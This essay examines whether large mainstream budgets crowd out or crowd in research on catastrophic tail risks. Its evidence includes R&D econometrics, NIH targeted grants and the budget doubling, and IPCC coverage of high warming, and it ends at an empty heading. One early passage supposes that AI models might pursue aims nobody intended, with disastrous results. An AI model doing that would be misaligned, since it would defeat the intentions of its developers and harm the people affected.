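# Whether mainstream funding of a cause crowds out or crowds in its tail-risk research

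## What crowding out and crowding in mean, and how to tell them apart

In economics, crowding out means that one kind of spending displaces another. The textbook example is a government that pays for research companies would have funded anyway, or hires the engineers they needed. Crowding in means that one kind of spending leads to more of another. Economists mostly use these terms in debates about public and private money, but they apply just as well within a single cause that has a large budget for ordinary work and a small research effort on the worst possible outcomes.

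Mainstream funding is money for the ordinary or central part of a cause. Tail-risk research studies outcomes that are improbable or disputed but catastrophic, and how to prevent them; the name comes from the thin end, or tail, of a probability distribution, where rare events lie. In climate change, governments and companies put very large sums into wind farms, solar panels and grids, while a small number of scientists study what would happen if the world became much hotter than most forecasts. In artificial intelligence, companies pay to train more capable models, while a smaller group works on the possibility that such models will pursue aims nobody intended, with disastrous results. Mainstream funding crowds out tail-risk research if there is less of that research than there would have been without the funding, and crowds it in if there is more.

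It isn't obvious whether mainstream funding will crowd tail-risk research in or out. A big programme trains people, builds instruments and makes a subject respectable, and some of that may help researchers who study catastrophes. It also competes for the same people and offers them safer careers. A funder can leave worst-case research to grow if ordinary climate or AI budgets increase it too. If those budgets displace it, the funder has to pay for it directly, and probably has to pay more each year that the boom continues.

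### Level, share and counterfactual

The level of tail-risk research is its absolute amount, in money, people or papers. Its share is that amount as a fraction of the whole field. The counterfactual is the amount there would have been without the mainstream money. Crowding out and crowding in are claims about how the level compares with the counterfactual. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so people tend to argue from the level or the share, depending on which figure they have.

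An invented example shows how far apart these can lie. Suppose that mainstream spending on some cause rises over ten years from 100 to 1,000 (millions of dollars, say) and tail-risk spending from 5 to 20. The level has quadrupled. The share has fallen from 5/105, or 4.8 per cent, to 20/1,020, or 2.0 per cent. Economists often summarise such a pair of movements as an elasticity, roughly the percentage change in one quantity for each one per cent change in the other. For large changes the usual measure is the ratio of the logarithms:

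elasticity = ln(20/5) / ln(1,000/100) = ln 4 / ln 10 ≈ 0.6

At an elasticity of 1, the tail-risk share of funding stays constant. Between 0 and 1, tail-risk spending rises but its share falls, and below 0, the spending itself falls. The elasticity of 0.6 only measures how the two budgets changed. Whether the boom helped also depends on what tail-risk spending would have been without it, and on what the money buys. If the boom also doubled researchers' pay, a budget of 20 now buys the work that 10 bought before. The table uses three guesses at what tail-risk spending would have been without the boom, and assumes that the whole tail-risk budget is spent on pay and that pay would not have changed without the boom.

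| Tail-risk spending without the boom | Spending with the boom | Effect in money | Effect in work, at the old rate of pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | +15 | +5 |
| 15 | 20 | +5 | −5 |
| 30 | 20 | −10 | −20 |

All three rows fit the same published budgets. If tail-risk spending would have reached 30 without the boom, perhaps because of a scientific discovery, then the boom crowded some of it out, even though spending quadrupled. In the middle row, the boom brought in money but reduced the amount of research done.

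Real data also show private funding rising in level while falling as a share of the total. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019) studied research and development (R&D) in 26 industries across 26 mostly rich OECD countries from 1987 to 2009. They estimated that a 10 per cent rise in government-funded R&D in an industry led companies there to spend about 5 per cent more of their own money on R&D the next year. This is crowding in, but the companies' share of the total still fell because their spending grew by a smaller percentage than the government's (an elasticity of about 0.5).

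*Where Does Energy R&D Come From?* (Popp and Newell, 2009) gives a sharper example, using the patents of twelve oil-refining companies sorted into technology groups. From 1973 to 1987, the years around the energy crises, the yearly numbers of alternative-energy and well-drilling patents tended to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.30. As percentages of each year's patents, they had a correlation of −0.65. Percentages have to add up to 100, so when one group's share rises, the combined share of the others must fall, even if their patent counts also rise. In the same way, tail-risk research can lose share without shrinking, because other research grew faster.

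Tail-risk research's share of funding still matters where the danger grows with mainstream spending. Clean energy makes extreme warming less likely, so a shrinking share for research on extremes may be tolerable. If each new generation of AI models brings new dangers, the amount of safety research needed may rise with spending on building them, and a fourfold increase may be too little. But that is a judgement about how much research is enough, and it doesn't imply that mainstream money displaced any.

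### Where the two compete

Two activities compete directly only if both need the same scarce thing, or shared input, such as trained researchers, computing power or telescope time. A solar developer buys panels, leases land and hires electricians. A company building a data centre pays for concrete, transformers and building crews. Neither needs climate modellers or safety researchers for this work, though safety researchers may want the chips inside the data centre. The headline budget is therefore a poor guide to the pressure on a small field. If 950 of the 1,000 in the example went on construction and 50 on research, tail-risk research would compete directly only with the 50.

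Popp and Newell tested a similar question for energy, asking whether American industries cut their own research when companies elsewhere in the economy spent more on energy R&D. Industries that did little energy research showed no sign of doing so, either in a sample that began in 1983 or in a smaller one that went back to the energy crises of the 1970s. In industries that did a lot of energy research, total R&D seemed to rise by less than the new energy spending, which hints at displacement, but Popp and Newell call these results ambiguous. They then looked at individual firms. Among 31 firms with alternative-energy patents, each additional energy patent was associated with about one fewer patent of other kinds, though the estimate was statistically significant in only some versions of the model. Among 13 firms in automotive technology they found no displacement, but they trust that result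 less because the sample is small. On this evidence, research projects compete most when they share a single firm's budget and laboratories.

Crowding out is worse when the supply of the shared input grows slowly. If the number of suitable scientists is fixed in the short run, new money can only move them around or raise their pay. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, argued that American research was in roughly this position. Most R&D spending goes on salaries, and he found that federal R&D spending noticeably raised scientists' pay, especially for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work is closely tied to defence. He reckoned that the usual estimates of what such spending achieves might therefore be 30 to 50 per cent too high. Employers without federal grants also faced the higher salaries, so they could afford less research.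 Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, criticised Washington for subsidising companies' demand for scientists without asking whether universities would train more of them.

Moretti and his co-authors are more optimistic. In simple correlations across the OECD industries, the number of R&D workers rose strongly with public money and their average pay rose by less, which suggests that people did move into these industries. But Moretti and his co-authors think these workers may have come from other industries or countries, so a gain for aerospace could be a loss elsewhere. This is a worry for a small field next to a booming one, because the small field may be the one that loses workers.

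A boom can raise pay at the top of a market, as it has for AI researchers. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to American employment records. In 2015 dollars, earnings of the top 1 per cent in industry rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021, while those of the top 1 per cent in universities rose from $301,000 to $392,000. A university group that studies catastrophic risks from AI has to recruit in that market, and may be able to hire very few of the people it wants, even with a budget that looks generous by academic standards.

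Shared inputs can also help the small field, because many of them outlast the project that paid for them. Moretti and colleagues point to laboratories that serve several projects and techniques that a scientist learns on one project and uses on the next. Once someone else has covered these fixed costs, work that was too expensive by itself becomes affordable. Running an extreme scenario on a climate model built for ordinary forecasts costs only the computer time and the labour of setting it up. In *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, Freeman and Van Reenen (2009) argue that a research grant trains the researcher as well as producing knowledge, and that the training is worth more in a young researcher, who has decades of work ahead. They add that basic research may lead to more applied research, but that within a fixed budget, more money for one still means less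 for the other.

So the same funding boom can hurt a neighbouring field in the boom's third year, when every trained person has several job offers, and help it in the fifteenth, when the students it funded are looking for new problems. Whether they can take up a different problem depends partly on how much it costs to move scientists between subjects.

Data from mainstream programmes are less certain to help tail-risk research. ScienceNews.dk's *Using AI gives researchers a career boost* reports that scientists who adopt AI tools gather in disciplines that already have large, well-ordered datasets, and that this concentration may draw resources away from emerging fields that have none. Research on worst cases is nearly always short of data, because most of the events it studies have never happened.

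### Attention, careers and interests

Some influences, such as legitimacy, don't depend on competition for inputs. A subject that looked eccentric can become a sensible thing to work on once important people take it seriously, even without new money. The best evidence comes from *Scientific Prizes and the Extraordinary Growth of Scientific Topics* (2020), which compares topics associated with a prize to topics that had looked similar on six measures beforehand. The prizewinning topics began to grow unusually fast in the first year after the award. Among the 2,853 prizewinning topics with records of grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), NIH funding was no higher than for the matched topics before the prize and did not increase afterwards. However, a prize singles out one topic, whereas a large budget for a whole cause may give legitimacy only to the cause's mainstream research.

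Career incentives also pull researchers towards mainstream topics. *Research Portfolio Analysis and Topic Prominence* (2017) ranks research topics by prominence and matches them to American grants. Of the 136 most prominent topics, all but three had funding; of the 21,841 least prominent, 3.7 per cent did. The gap is less telling than it looks, because each group contains about 25,000 American authors, which leaves the least prominent topics with barely more than one author apiece, and at least a quarter of the matches are wrong. Still, a young scientist choosing a subject would conclude that prominent topics are more likely to be funded.

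Reviewers can reinforce the pull. When mainstream funding expands, the new reviewers come mainly from the mainstream. *Scientific novelty beyond the experiment* describes conservatism in peer review as a useful guard against error that can also delay legitimate but unfamiliar work. Tail-risk research is more exposed to this than most research because it relies on low probabilities and long chains of inference, and a reviewer who asks for direct evidence of a catastrophe is asking for something that only a catastrophe could provide.

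The host, the organisation that employs or pays the researcher, may prefer that nobody find a danger in its product. *The Science for Profit Model* sets out how corporations influence which studies scientists carry out and publish, so that evidence of benefit accumulates while evidence of harm remains scarce. The studies can be sound and still overlook the relevant question. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites work by Fabbri and colleagues on research projects sponsored by the food industry, of which 40 per cent looked at lack of exercise as a cause of ill health and 10 per cent at highly processed food. Findings can also favour the sponsor. *Addressing social media platforms’ influence on academic research* describes a comparison by Schillinger and colleagues in which most industry-sponsored studies of sugary drinks reported no effect on weight or diabetes,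 while nearly all independent studies found a link.

This does not necessarily apply to every catastrophe, since a company has some reason to study a disaster that would ruin it along with everybody else. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that corporate AI research leans towards testing models and aligning them with their developers' intentions before release, and pays less attention to problems such as bias after release. In this case the host is steering the agenda, but not clearly away from the worst case. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, is more concerned about neglect. Its *Innovation Lightbulb* lists AI interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, among the kinds of research that offer little short-term return to any one company and so need public money.

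Relabelling changes the count without changing the research. Once a danger becomes fashionable, researchers have an incentive to describe existing work as work on that danger. Suppose that 12 of the 20 in the invented example were ordinary flood planning under a new title. The true level would then be 8, the elasticity would be about 0.2, and most of the apparent growth would come from relabelling. The count can also be too low if researchers hide work on a disreputable worst case under a duller title.

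### What would show cause

A low share is weak evidence of displacement. In the invented example, tail-risk research made up under 5 per cent of the field before the boom began. It may be small because few funders care about it, because there are few good projects, or because it can use only a dozen theorists with computers while the ordinary work needs factories. Parallel growth is also weak evidence of crowding in. A run of extreme summers could persuade governments to spend more on both clean energy and worst-case research, without either increase causing the other.

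Crowding out and crowding in are easier to tell apart when mainstream funding changes for reasons unrelated to the small field. Moretti and colleagues used such changes to study how public R&D funding affects private R&D. Governments might favour thriving industries, which would make public money look more effective than it is, or prop up failing ones, which would make it look less effective. Defence budgets, however, mostly follow wars and politics. American military R&D rose under Reagan, fell after the Cold War and rose again after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and each change affected aerospace much more than textiles. So they predicted each industry's defence R&D from the national total and the share that such industries had been getting in the United States and France, and used only the predicted part. They also checked whether the effect came simply from armies buying more equipment,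 and found that military wages and non-research purchases had no relation to private R&D.

Think tanks that lobby for research budgets cite such results with some confidence. ITIF's *Debunking the Myth That Federal R&D Investment “Crowds Out” Private R&D* calls crowding out an urban myth. The evidence on public and private R&D does lean against crowding out, subject to Goolsbee's warning about pay, but it applies only partly to tail-risk research. An aircraft maker spends its own money after a defence contract because it hopes to sell something, whereas hardly anybody sells protection against a very unlikely catastrophe.

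Borrowing the method is also difficult because an epidemic or a terrorist attack can bring in a great deal of mainstream money while making people think harder about worse ones. If tail-risk research then grows, the cause may be fear rather than the money. A budget that rose because of an election or a trade dispute would be a cleaner case.

Earmarks can also help distinguish crowding out from crowding in. An earmark is money or a duty reserved by rule for one purpose, so that an administrator can't divert it to something more popular. If a mainstream budget doubles and only the earmarked part of the tail-risk work holds steady, the unprotected part was probably being crowded out. But an earmark's effect has to be measured by the change in total funding, because other funders may respond by giving less. If a government earmarks 10 units of funding for research on catastrophes and other funders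 withdraw 7 because they think the need is met, the field gains 3 units rather than 10.

If neither of these is possible, one can compare people or subjects that were alike until the money came. Jacob and Lefgren did this with applications to the NIH from 1980 to 2000. *The Effects of Research & Development Funding on Scientific Productivity* describes their regression discontinuity design, which compares applicants who just won a grant with applicants who just missed one. *The Impact of Research Funding on Knowledge Creation and Dissemination* (2020) reports that winning a grant led to about one additional publication over the next five years. Many of the unsuccessful applicants presumably found other money and carried on. Crediting the NIH with every paper its grant-holders wrote would greatly overstate the effect of its funding.

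*The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) makes a similar near-miss comparison, between researchers whose papers a leading AI conference accepted and similar researchers whose papers it rejected. It finds that acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top technology firm over the next one to three years by 2 to 6 percentage points. Researchers who move publish less, and the paper estimates that the public literature loses about 1,000 AI papers a year and about 2,000 in other parts of computer science. Some of the missing work surely continues unpublished inside companies, and neither figure separates out research on catastrophic risks. But because the larger loss fell outside AI, a neighbouring field may have lost people to the boom, which would make it a poor guide to what would have happened without one.

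Tail-risk research is also hard to study statistically because its fields can be small. Moretti and colleagues had about 5,000 observations, but a field that studies one particular catastrophe may consist of a few dozen people, and one professor arriving or one grant ending can change its level of research by a tenth. In a field that small, we can often learn more from a record of who joined, what they did before and who paid them than from a regression.

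## Paying scientists to change subject: the US National Institutes of Health

A funding boom can drain or fill a small field only as fast as scientists are willing to change subject. Economists have measured this willingness best at the NIH, the world's largest single funder of biomedical research. Most NIH grants are open, meaning that scientists can propose almost anything and other scientists judge the proposals. The agency also makes small earmarks by issuing calls for applications on set topics, such as treatments for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children, with roughly $2–3 million set aside for each call. A scientist whose past work doesn't fit a call has to decide whether the money is worth a change of direction.

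### The price of a small change

*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers 2020) used those decisions to estimate what a change of direction costs. Myers measured how far each scientist would have to move by comparing the text of each call with the scientist's earlier publications, using an algorithm that the National Library of Medicine developed to find related articles. Two texts score as similar if both make heavy use of the same rare topics. He then paired roughly 140,000 scientists with the calls they could have answered. This gave 20.2 million pairs, of which about one in 1,800 led to an application.

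It would be a mistake simply to ask whether bigger calls attracted more applicants. Scientists know that a big call will also attract rivals, and this puts some of them off, so the raw numbers understate the pull of money. Myers therefore worked in stages. He predicted each scientist's chance of applying from the size of the call and its similarity to the scientist's work. For each scientist, he added up everybody else's predicted chances, which gave the number of competitors that the scientist should expect. Then he estimated:

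chance of applying = α + σ × similarity + φ × size of call + δ × expected competitors

The ratio of σ to φ shows how much extra money would make up for a given loss of similarity. In one version of the model in the online appendix, Myers finds that one standard deviation more money adds 4.1 applications per 10,000 pairs (2.4 if he ignores competitors), while one standard deviation more similarity adds 17.5. The people who answer a call are overwhelmingly those already close to its topic. According to the American Economic Association's summary of the paper, *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the effect of being in the top percentile of similarity is roughly 100 times that of being at the 80th percentile.

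In the lecture slides *The Economics of Science*, Myers (2024) puts the elasticity at about 0.1, meaning that a 10 per cent increase in expected funding changes research direction by about 1 per cent. The abstract of the published article says that a small change requires "a substantial amount of funding", without giving a dollar figure. According to the article's appendix, scientists would need a fourfold increase in expected grant money to accept a project one standard deviation less similar to their past work.

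A scientist can move one standard deviation without changing careers. The appendix gives the example of a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. Three possible next projects would all look like virology to an outsider: a trial of a dengue vaccine in the same species, a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV, and a method for tracking genetic changes in viruses. Each is about one standard deviation further from the Zika work than the one before.

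The 2018 working paper gave the fourfold increase in its abstract, which Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) reprints, and translated it into an extra $1 million per year. In a post for the London School of Economics, Myers wrote instead that a scientist would expect roughly $4 million for a change of 30 per cent, a size common in the data. No common NIH grant is that large. The dollar amounts depend on the assumed size of the change and length of the grant, so the elasticity and the fourfold increase are safer to apply to other fields.

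Myers also found that the calls paid better than open grants. Applicants to the calls were more likely to win, and their awards were about 9 per cent larger in the first year than open awards in the same research area. When he compared awards to the same scientist, the gap was about 22 per cent. If scientists could change subject freely, more of them would have entered the calls until this advantage disappeared. Some of the premium may compensate for other things that scientists dislike about the calls, so it is weaker evidence than the entry model.

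Changing subject is expensive partly because a single laboratory instrument often costs more than $100,000. Knowledge and taste also matter, as do the people already in the field. *Toward a more scientific science* (2018) reports that after a star scientist dies, researchers who had not worked in that field before enter it and write papers that are disproportionately likely to be highly cited. Presumably they could have done this work earlier, but something about the established field kept them out. Grants can pay for equipment, but they do little to reduce a dominant professor's influence on a field.

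### What the calls achieved

Targeted grants can be worthwhile despite high switching costs. To measure the grants' effects, Myers compared scientists whose proposals were of equal quality but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on NIH budgets. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the topic of the call. In the published article, Myers concludes that the calls attracted more productive scientists, and that this may more than offset the extra cost. Myers was more cautious in the earlier working paper, judging the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research to be about equal. In the fullest version of the published estimates, winning either type of grant led scientists to publish in journals with an average impact factor about 7 per cent higher, so the quality of their work doesn't seem to have suffered.

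Myers's accounts differ on how long the change lasts. In the post, he wrote that the shifts in output and direction fade after four to five years, and that a lasting change may take much larger sums. In his 2024 slides, he answered "yes" to the question of whether the redirections persist. If the earlier account is right, a single funding call on a neglected catastrophe would produce a few years of work from people who then return to their earlier research.

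Like an earmark for tail-risk research, the calls are often meant to support neglected work. NIH staff told Myers that they often write calls to fill gaps in the agency's portfolio, and a former director of its mental health institute said one purpose was to open up neglected fields. The agency doesn't seem to choose topics because they are fashionable. But Congress also asks for research on particular diseases, partly in response to lobbying, and the agency tends to broaden such requests. After the Zika outbreak of 2016, the call for a Zika vaccine also covered many drug-resistant bacteria and emerging viruses. Money earmarked for an unlikely catastrophe could likewise be spread over more familiar dangers.

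### The doubling of 1998–2003

Myers's calls were small, and he warns that his results apply to targeted grants on the scale the NIH used. The doubling of the agency's whole budget, from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003, is the obvious case for studying the effect of a very large sum. Scientists had good reason to expect the increase while it lasted. Hollon, in *NIH Budget Maintains Doubling Momentum*, reported at the halfway point that Congress had just approved a 14 per cent rise and that the incoming president, George W. Bush, had supported the doubling in his campaign. Growth stopped after the doubling. Freeman and Van Reenen (2008), in *Be Careful What You Wish For*, calculate that the doubling was a 66 per cent rise after allowing for the rising cost of biomedical research, and that by 2007 the budget had lost 10.9 per cent of its real value.

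In *Double research funding?*, the economist Adam Jaffe argued that the surge had hurt American life scientists. Universities predictably responded to the money by training more scientists and expanding and building laboratories. By the time these were ready, inflation was reducing the budget's value every year. Jaffe generally favours more money for science, but he objected to the speed of the increase and its sudden stop.

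Freeman and Van Reenen explain the mechanism by analogy with factories. A company that expects higher sales invests heavily until it has enough machines, and then cuts its investment even if sales stay high. Hiring is the equivalent investment in research. Suppose that a field of 100 scientists needs 3 recruits a year to replace those who retire. If its budget grows by 15 per cent a year and staff numbers keep pace, it hires 18. When the budget levels off, it hires only 3 again, so job openings fall by five-sixths without a budget cut.

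Growing fast also costs more than growing slowly. Many economic models assume that adjustment costs rise with the square of the growth rate. On that assumption, five years of growth at 15 per cent cost 5 × 15² = 1,125 units and ten years at 7 per cent cost 10 × 7² = 490, though both roughly double the budget. Freeman and Van Reenen can't show directly that a slower increase would have produced more science, but they point out that the number of biomedical papers from American laboratories kept growing at about its earlier pace, and that biology and medicine did not gain a larger share of the country's scientific articles.

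Many of the surplus scientists applied to the NIH again. Between 2003 and 2006 the agency cut new awards by 20 per cent, yet new submissions grew, and by 2007 successful applicants were submitting about two proposals for each award. *Understanding and Modeling NIH Research Grant Success Rates*, which follows the figures through fiscal 2025, describes a general pattern in which applications rise most a year or two after budget growth slows. These counts leave out anyone who gave up on the NIH and took up something else, including work in a small neighbouring field. But they suggest that scientists who can't get money for their usual work often write more proposals for it before they consider another subject.

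Scarce funding may also have made the proposals more cautious. Freeman and Van Reenen worry that researchers who fear losing their laboratories will prefer manageable, fashionable topics. If so, mainstream scientists are less likely to take an interest in remote catastrophes during a slump that follows a boom.

### Higher pay, and more patents

Goolsbee used the government's regular survey of households to trace a rise in scientists' pay to federal research money, but the rise did not reach every occupation. *Rerouting the pork barrel*, a commentary on his paper, reports no such rise for mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who had little to do with defence. It does report one for electrical engineers, which made research more expensive for computer manufacturers. On Goolsbee's figures, a dollar buys only about 67 to 77 per cent of the research that the usual estimates imply.

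The most careful study of NIH money and private research, *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019), is more encouraging. It examines whether NIH grants led drug and biotechnology companies to patent more or merely replaced work the companies would have done. It divides NIH spending by disease, scientific approach and year, so that research on the genetics of Alzheimer's disease in a given year is one area. The effect of the grants is hard to isolate because the NIH may fund promising areas where companies would have patented more anyway.

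Azoulay and colleagues got round this problem by using the way the agency awards grants. About 180 committees, each responsible for a scientific topic, score the applications. The NIH's 27 institutes and centres, most of them responsible for a disease or a part of the body, then fund their applications in order of rank until the money runs out. Near the cutoff, whether an application gets funded is close to luck. If ten applications from one area fall near the cutoff, about five should get funding. If seven do, the area has had a windfall of two grants. These windfalls allowed the researchers to isolate changes in funding that had nothing to do with an area's promise.

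Azoulay and colleagues found that an extra $10 million in NIH funding led to 2.7 additional private patents, or about one for every two or three grants. Their 2015 working paper had put the figure at 2.3. They counted patents on related subjects even when these did not cite NIH research, so the estimate already allows for companies that cut back because the government was doing the work. Half of the additional patents concerned diseases other than the one the NIH had funded. Companies also seemed to increase patenting in one area without neglecting others, a more encouraging result than Popp and Newell's for firms with alternative-energy patents.

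Goolsbee's finding is compatible with that of Azoulay and colleagues, whose patent study compares research areas. If NIH spending raises biologists' pay in every area, that comparison can't detect the increase. A small field that hires the same biologists would also have to pay more, whether or not it could use the new discoveries.

### What slow movement means for a small field

None of these studies measures tail-risk research, so any conclusions about it are inferences. Even the doubling of the NIH budget is hard to use as a test, because the anthrax attacks of 2001 came in the middle of it and led to biodefence grants that were made for separate reasons.

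Myers's estimates suggest that a small field will not quickly lose its established scientists to a boom in grants elsewhere. If it takes a fourfold increase in expected funding to move a virologist one step within virology, a moderately richer programme in a neighbouring field is unlikely to attract many people whose work is quite different. Scientists move more readily between similar kinds of work. Someone who studies extreme warming with an ordinary climate model, for example, can switch to ordinary forecasts without learning much. Scientists are also more likely to leave for a higher salary than for a larger research grant. Myers did not study salary offers, which matter a great deal in the movement of AI researchers into companies.

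Students have less to give up than established scientists, because they haven't yet built a laboratory or a reputation. A boom can therefore shrink a small field by attracting its potential recruits, even if none of its current researchers leave for the mainstream. In a field of 40 people spread evenly over 30-year careers, 20 would remain after 15 years without new recruits. All of them would have worked in the field for at least 15 years, with no one to succeed them. A yearly headcount would show a gradual decline that looked like ordinary retirement.

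Special grants for newcomers may not fix this. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked academics in a national survey how hypothetical grants, randomly varied in size and length, would change their research. Longer grants made respondents more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure, so a secure post in an unfashionable subject may be worth more to a young scientist than a long grant.

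The same switching costs make a well-funded field a poor source of experienced researchers for other fields. Cancer researchers may be slow to move into work on unlikely pandemics, even if cancer research has more scientists than it can support. Knowledge moves between fields more easily than people do. The companies that took out patents on other diseases could use NIH results without hiring the scientists who produced them. But those companies had their own laboratories and staff, and a small field needs at least a few people who can read the mainstream literature and see what is useful in it.

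There is even an argument that slow movement is good for neglected subjects. In his slides, Myers sets out a model by Daron Acemoglu (2011) in which scientists divide their time between a technology that people want now and an alternative that they may want later. If demand shifts to the alternative with probability p, and somebody else improves on the scientist's work first with probability v, a successful improvement to the alternative is worth

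(1 − v) × p × (1 + λ)

to the scientist, where λ is the size of the improvement. Society also gains when others build on the work, which adds v × p × (1 + λ)². With p = 0.1, v = 0.5 and λ = 1, the improvement is worth 0.1 to the scientist and 0.3 to society. On the same assumptions, society values an improvement to the technology in current demand at only about 1.6 times what the scientist does. Scientists who could move freely would therefore spend too little time on the alternative. Myers notes that adjustment costs push the other way, because people who are stuck in an unpopular field are still there if it suddenly becomes valuable. Research on a catastrophe that may never happen fits the description of the alternative quite well, although the model says nothing about how the first people came to work on it.

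A funder who wants more people in such a field would do best to start with scientists already close to it, and could use text similarity to list them. The funder might also pay for the move itself. Myers observes that virtually no major funder does this, and that he knows of no grant meant simply to let scientists change their laboratories' focus. Funders almost always expect papers in return, and a scientist who spends the first two years learning a new subject won't have many.

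## High-warming scenarios in climate science

Climate change attracts far more money than the NIH does, yet some of the scientists who study its worst outcomes complain that the rest of the field neglects those outcomes. Most of their evidence comes from counting the temperatures mentioned in reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments. Critics who looked at the emissions scenarios in the same reports drew the opposite conclusion. If such a well-funded field did neglect its worst case, that would look like crowding out.

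### What the climate budget buys

The Climate Policy Initiative, a research organisation, adds up public and private climate investment worldwide each year. Its *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2026* (Abraham, de Aragão Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) puts the total for 2024 at $2,008 billion, about twice the 2019 figure, and estimates about $2,060 billion for 2025. Energy systems received $954 billion in 2024, transport $497 billion, and buildings and infrastructure $364 billion, together 90 per cent of the total. Projects solely for adapting to a warmer climate received $64 billion. Households alone spent about five times that on purchases such as electric cars, heat pumps and efficient appliances.

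The Climate Policy Initiative does not list research among its sectors. According to its methods guide, *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2025* (2025), it mainly tracks the deployment of climate solutions, plus some support for policy and training. An earlier guide, *The Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2023 Methodology* (2023), excludes companies' research on new technology because the price of the finished project already covers it, so counting it separately would count the money twice.

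Most of the $2 trillion in clean-energy investment does not compete directly with worst-case research. Competition for people and computers happens within climate research, which produces about 50,000 papers and studies a year, according to a statement the IPCC issued in May 2026. Clean-energy investment may still affect worst-case research indirectly, because governments and investors spending heavily to meet a climate target will want research on how to meet it.

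### Counting temperatures in IPCC reports

Jehn, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Betting on the best case*, compared how often the IPCC mentions each level of warming with how likely that level is. They searched six IPCC reports published from 2013 to 2019 for every temperature written as a number followed by °C. The reports were the three main volumes of the fifth assessment and the special reports on 1.5 °C of warming, on land, and on the oceans and ice.

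Jehn and colleagues took their probabilities from *Climate Shock*, a 2015 book in which the economists Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman estimate how likely each level of warming is at a given concentration of carbon dioxide. Their study focused on concentrations of 550 and 700 parts per million (ppm), at a time when the actual level was a little over 410. Jehn and colleagues read official forecasts as implying that the concentration would reach 550 ppm if governments carried out all their stated policies and plans. It would pass 700 ppm by 2100 in many of the scenarios that climate modellers use.

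At 700 ppm, warming of 3 °C or more has a probability of about two-thirds, but it made up just over 10 per cent of temperature mentions. Warming of 6 °C or more has a probability of 10 per cent and made up less than 1 per cent. Over half of all mentions were of 1.5 °C, largely because of the special report on 1.5 °C that governments requested at the Paris climate summit in 2015. When Jehn and colleagues excluded that report, mentions of 1.5 °C fell but were still well above what its probability would justify.

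The IPCC covers very high warming even less than the raw count suggests, because many of the high temperatures counted have nothing to do with future global warming. Jehn and colleagues checked the mentions between 5 °C and 10 °C by hand. At 7 °C, 57 per cent referred to a change in the world's average temperature; at 10 °C, none did. Most of the mentions that did refer to such a change concerned warming since the last ice age, or estimates of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. The fifth assessment's volume on impacts mentions 8 °C three times, including once about local warming in the Arctic and once about the temperature that suits salmon.

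But the size of the mismatch depends heavily on the concentration. Jehn and colleagues report that, with the special report left out, research focus and probability overlap at around 550 ppm, the concentration they expected from stated policies. They doubted that the world would stay that low without radical social and economic change. It is reasonable to doubt that governments will keep their promises, but a reader who trusts those promises would find much less neglect in the same data.

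The follow-up, Jehn, Kemp and colleagues' *Focus of the IPCC Assessment Reports Has Shifted to Lower Temperatures* (2022), covers about 11,000 mentions of temperature in IPCC reports published up to April 2022. In the first four assessments, temperatures above and below 2 °C received roughly equal coverage, and mentions of more than 4 °C rose slightly. The focus shifted sharply towards 2 °C in the fifth assessment (2013 and 2014). The sixth put still more weight on 1.5 °C and 2 °C, and only 14 per cent of its mentions are of temperatures above 2 °C. That 14 per cent excludes mentions of exactly 2 °C but includes temperatures such as 2.5 °C, which is hardly an extreme outcome.

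The special report accounts for little of the change, since removing it reduces the share of 1.5 °C in the sixth assessment from 49 to 45 per cent. Jehn, Kemp and colleagues also checked 60 randomly chosen mentions of each temperature. About 70 to 90 per cent of the mentions of temperatures up to 4 °C referred to the global average, compared with 10 to 40 per cent for higher temperatures.

Both papers compare attention with probability, so they are partly about fairly likely outcomes. In a University of Giessen press release, Jehn argues that research should focus on stronger warming as long as the world is heading towards it, and the release cites forecasts of 2.4 to 2.8 °C under current measures. Jehn is objecting to neglect of the likely case, which climate scientists could fully correct by writing many papers on 2.6 °C of warming without doing any tail-risk research.

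### A research agenda for catastrophe

*Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) addresses tail risk more directly, arguing that scientists know dangerously little about whether climate change could cause societies to collapse worldwide or even drive humans extinct. The paper cites both temperature counts as evidence, but this support is less independent than it seems because Luke Kemp also co-authored both counts.

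*Climate Endgame* treats warming of 3 °C or more by 2100 as extreme. It defines a global catastrophe as the loss of a quarter of the world's population together with severe disruption of vital systems such as food supply, and concedes that such thresholds are partly arbitrary. Its research agenda has four parts:

- Earth scientists would study how the planet behaves over the long term under extreme warming, including the loss of ice sheets and the conditions that led to past mass extinctions.
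- Researchers on health and food would look for ways in which warming could kill or sicken very large numbers of people, above all through famine, extreme weather, conflict and diseases carried by animals such as mosquitoes.
- Social scientists would examine how a climate shock might spread through political instability, war or a financial crisis, and how people's responses could make it worse.
- Teams from all these fields would combine the results into "integrated catastrophe assessments", which would also consider other dangers such as large volcanic eruptions.

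Some of the other evidence in *Climate Endgame* is more persuasive than the temperature counts. Kemp and colleagues cite a review of 2,143 papers on climate and health, mostly from 1985 to 2013, of which 189 (9 per cent) had a dedicated discussion of more extreme health effects or of wider crises involving migration, famine or conflict. They also point out that none of the IPCC's fourteen special reports had dealt with catastrophic climate change, and that the sixth assessment found very few publications on catastrophic scenarios. Nobody knows what the right share of health papers would be, but the review at least counts papers on how a catastrophe might happen, whereas a mention of 4 °C could come from almost any kind of study.

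### The case for the opposite conclusion

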